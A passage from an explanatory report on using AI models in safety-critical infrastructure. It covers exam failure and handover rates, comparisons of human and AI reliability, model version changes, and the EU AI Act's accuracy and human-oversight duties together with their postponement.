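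Designers might also have the model hand over to a person whenever it is unsure, but the exam results give little reason to rely on this. The models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in fewer than one in five of the failed cases that Kelly and colleagues examined. Anthropic's models did so in 39% of their failed cases and OpenAI's in 7%. A refusal to answer could also trigger a handover if a person were available, but it would be a failure if the system had to act at once.

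People are not always a better choice for the final decision either. *Reliability or ethics* (Söffker and Shyshova, 2025) describes an experiment in which objects in road traffic had to be recognised under time pressure. People working alone made errors about 15% of the time when they had six or eight seconds, and 20% when they had five. The AI system did better alone. It was not a general-purpose language model, but the result supports the paper's argument that designers should compare the reliability of each arrangement before they give a person the final decision.

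Models are also improving quickly. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, the success rate rose from about 12% to 66.3%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on whole families in the exam, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. These gains suggest that today's failure rates may not last.

Model changes also make evidence go out of date, and users may not control when they happen. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their exam, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A plant that relied on a model would need the supplier to keep the tested version available, or would have to repeat the tests before accepting a new one.

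### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. A company that adapts a general-purpose model for such a use takes on these duties, even though the model is not high-risk in itself.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy and the method used to measure it in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the provider may use backups or other redundancy to achieve this. The Act sets no maximum failure rate. A provider could state that a model was right 98% of the time without mentioning that it was right on all 16 tries in only 92% of families.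 However, the requirement for consistent performance gives regulators a reason to ask for both figures.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The oversight must suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so it leaves room for automatic action. But effective oversight is harder to imagine when the system acts faster than a person can respond.

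The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The European Commission proposed the delay partly because the technical standards that would help providers comply were not ready.
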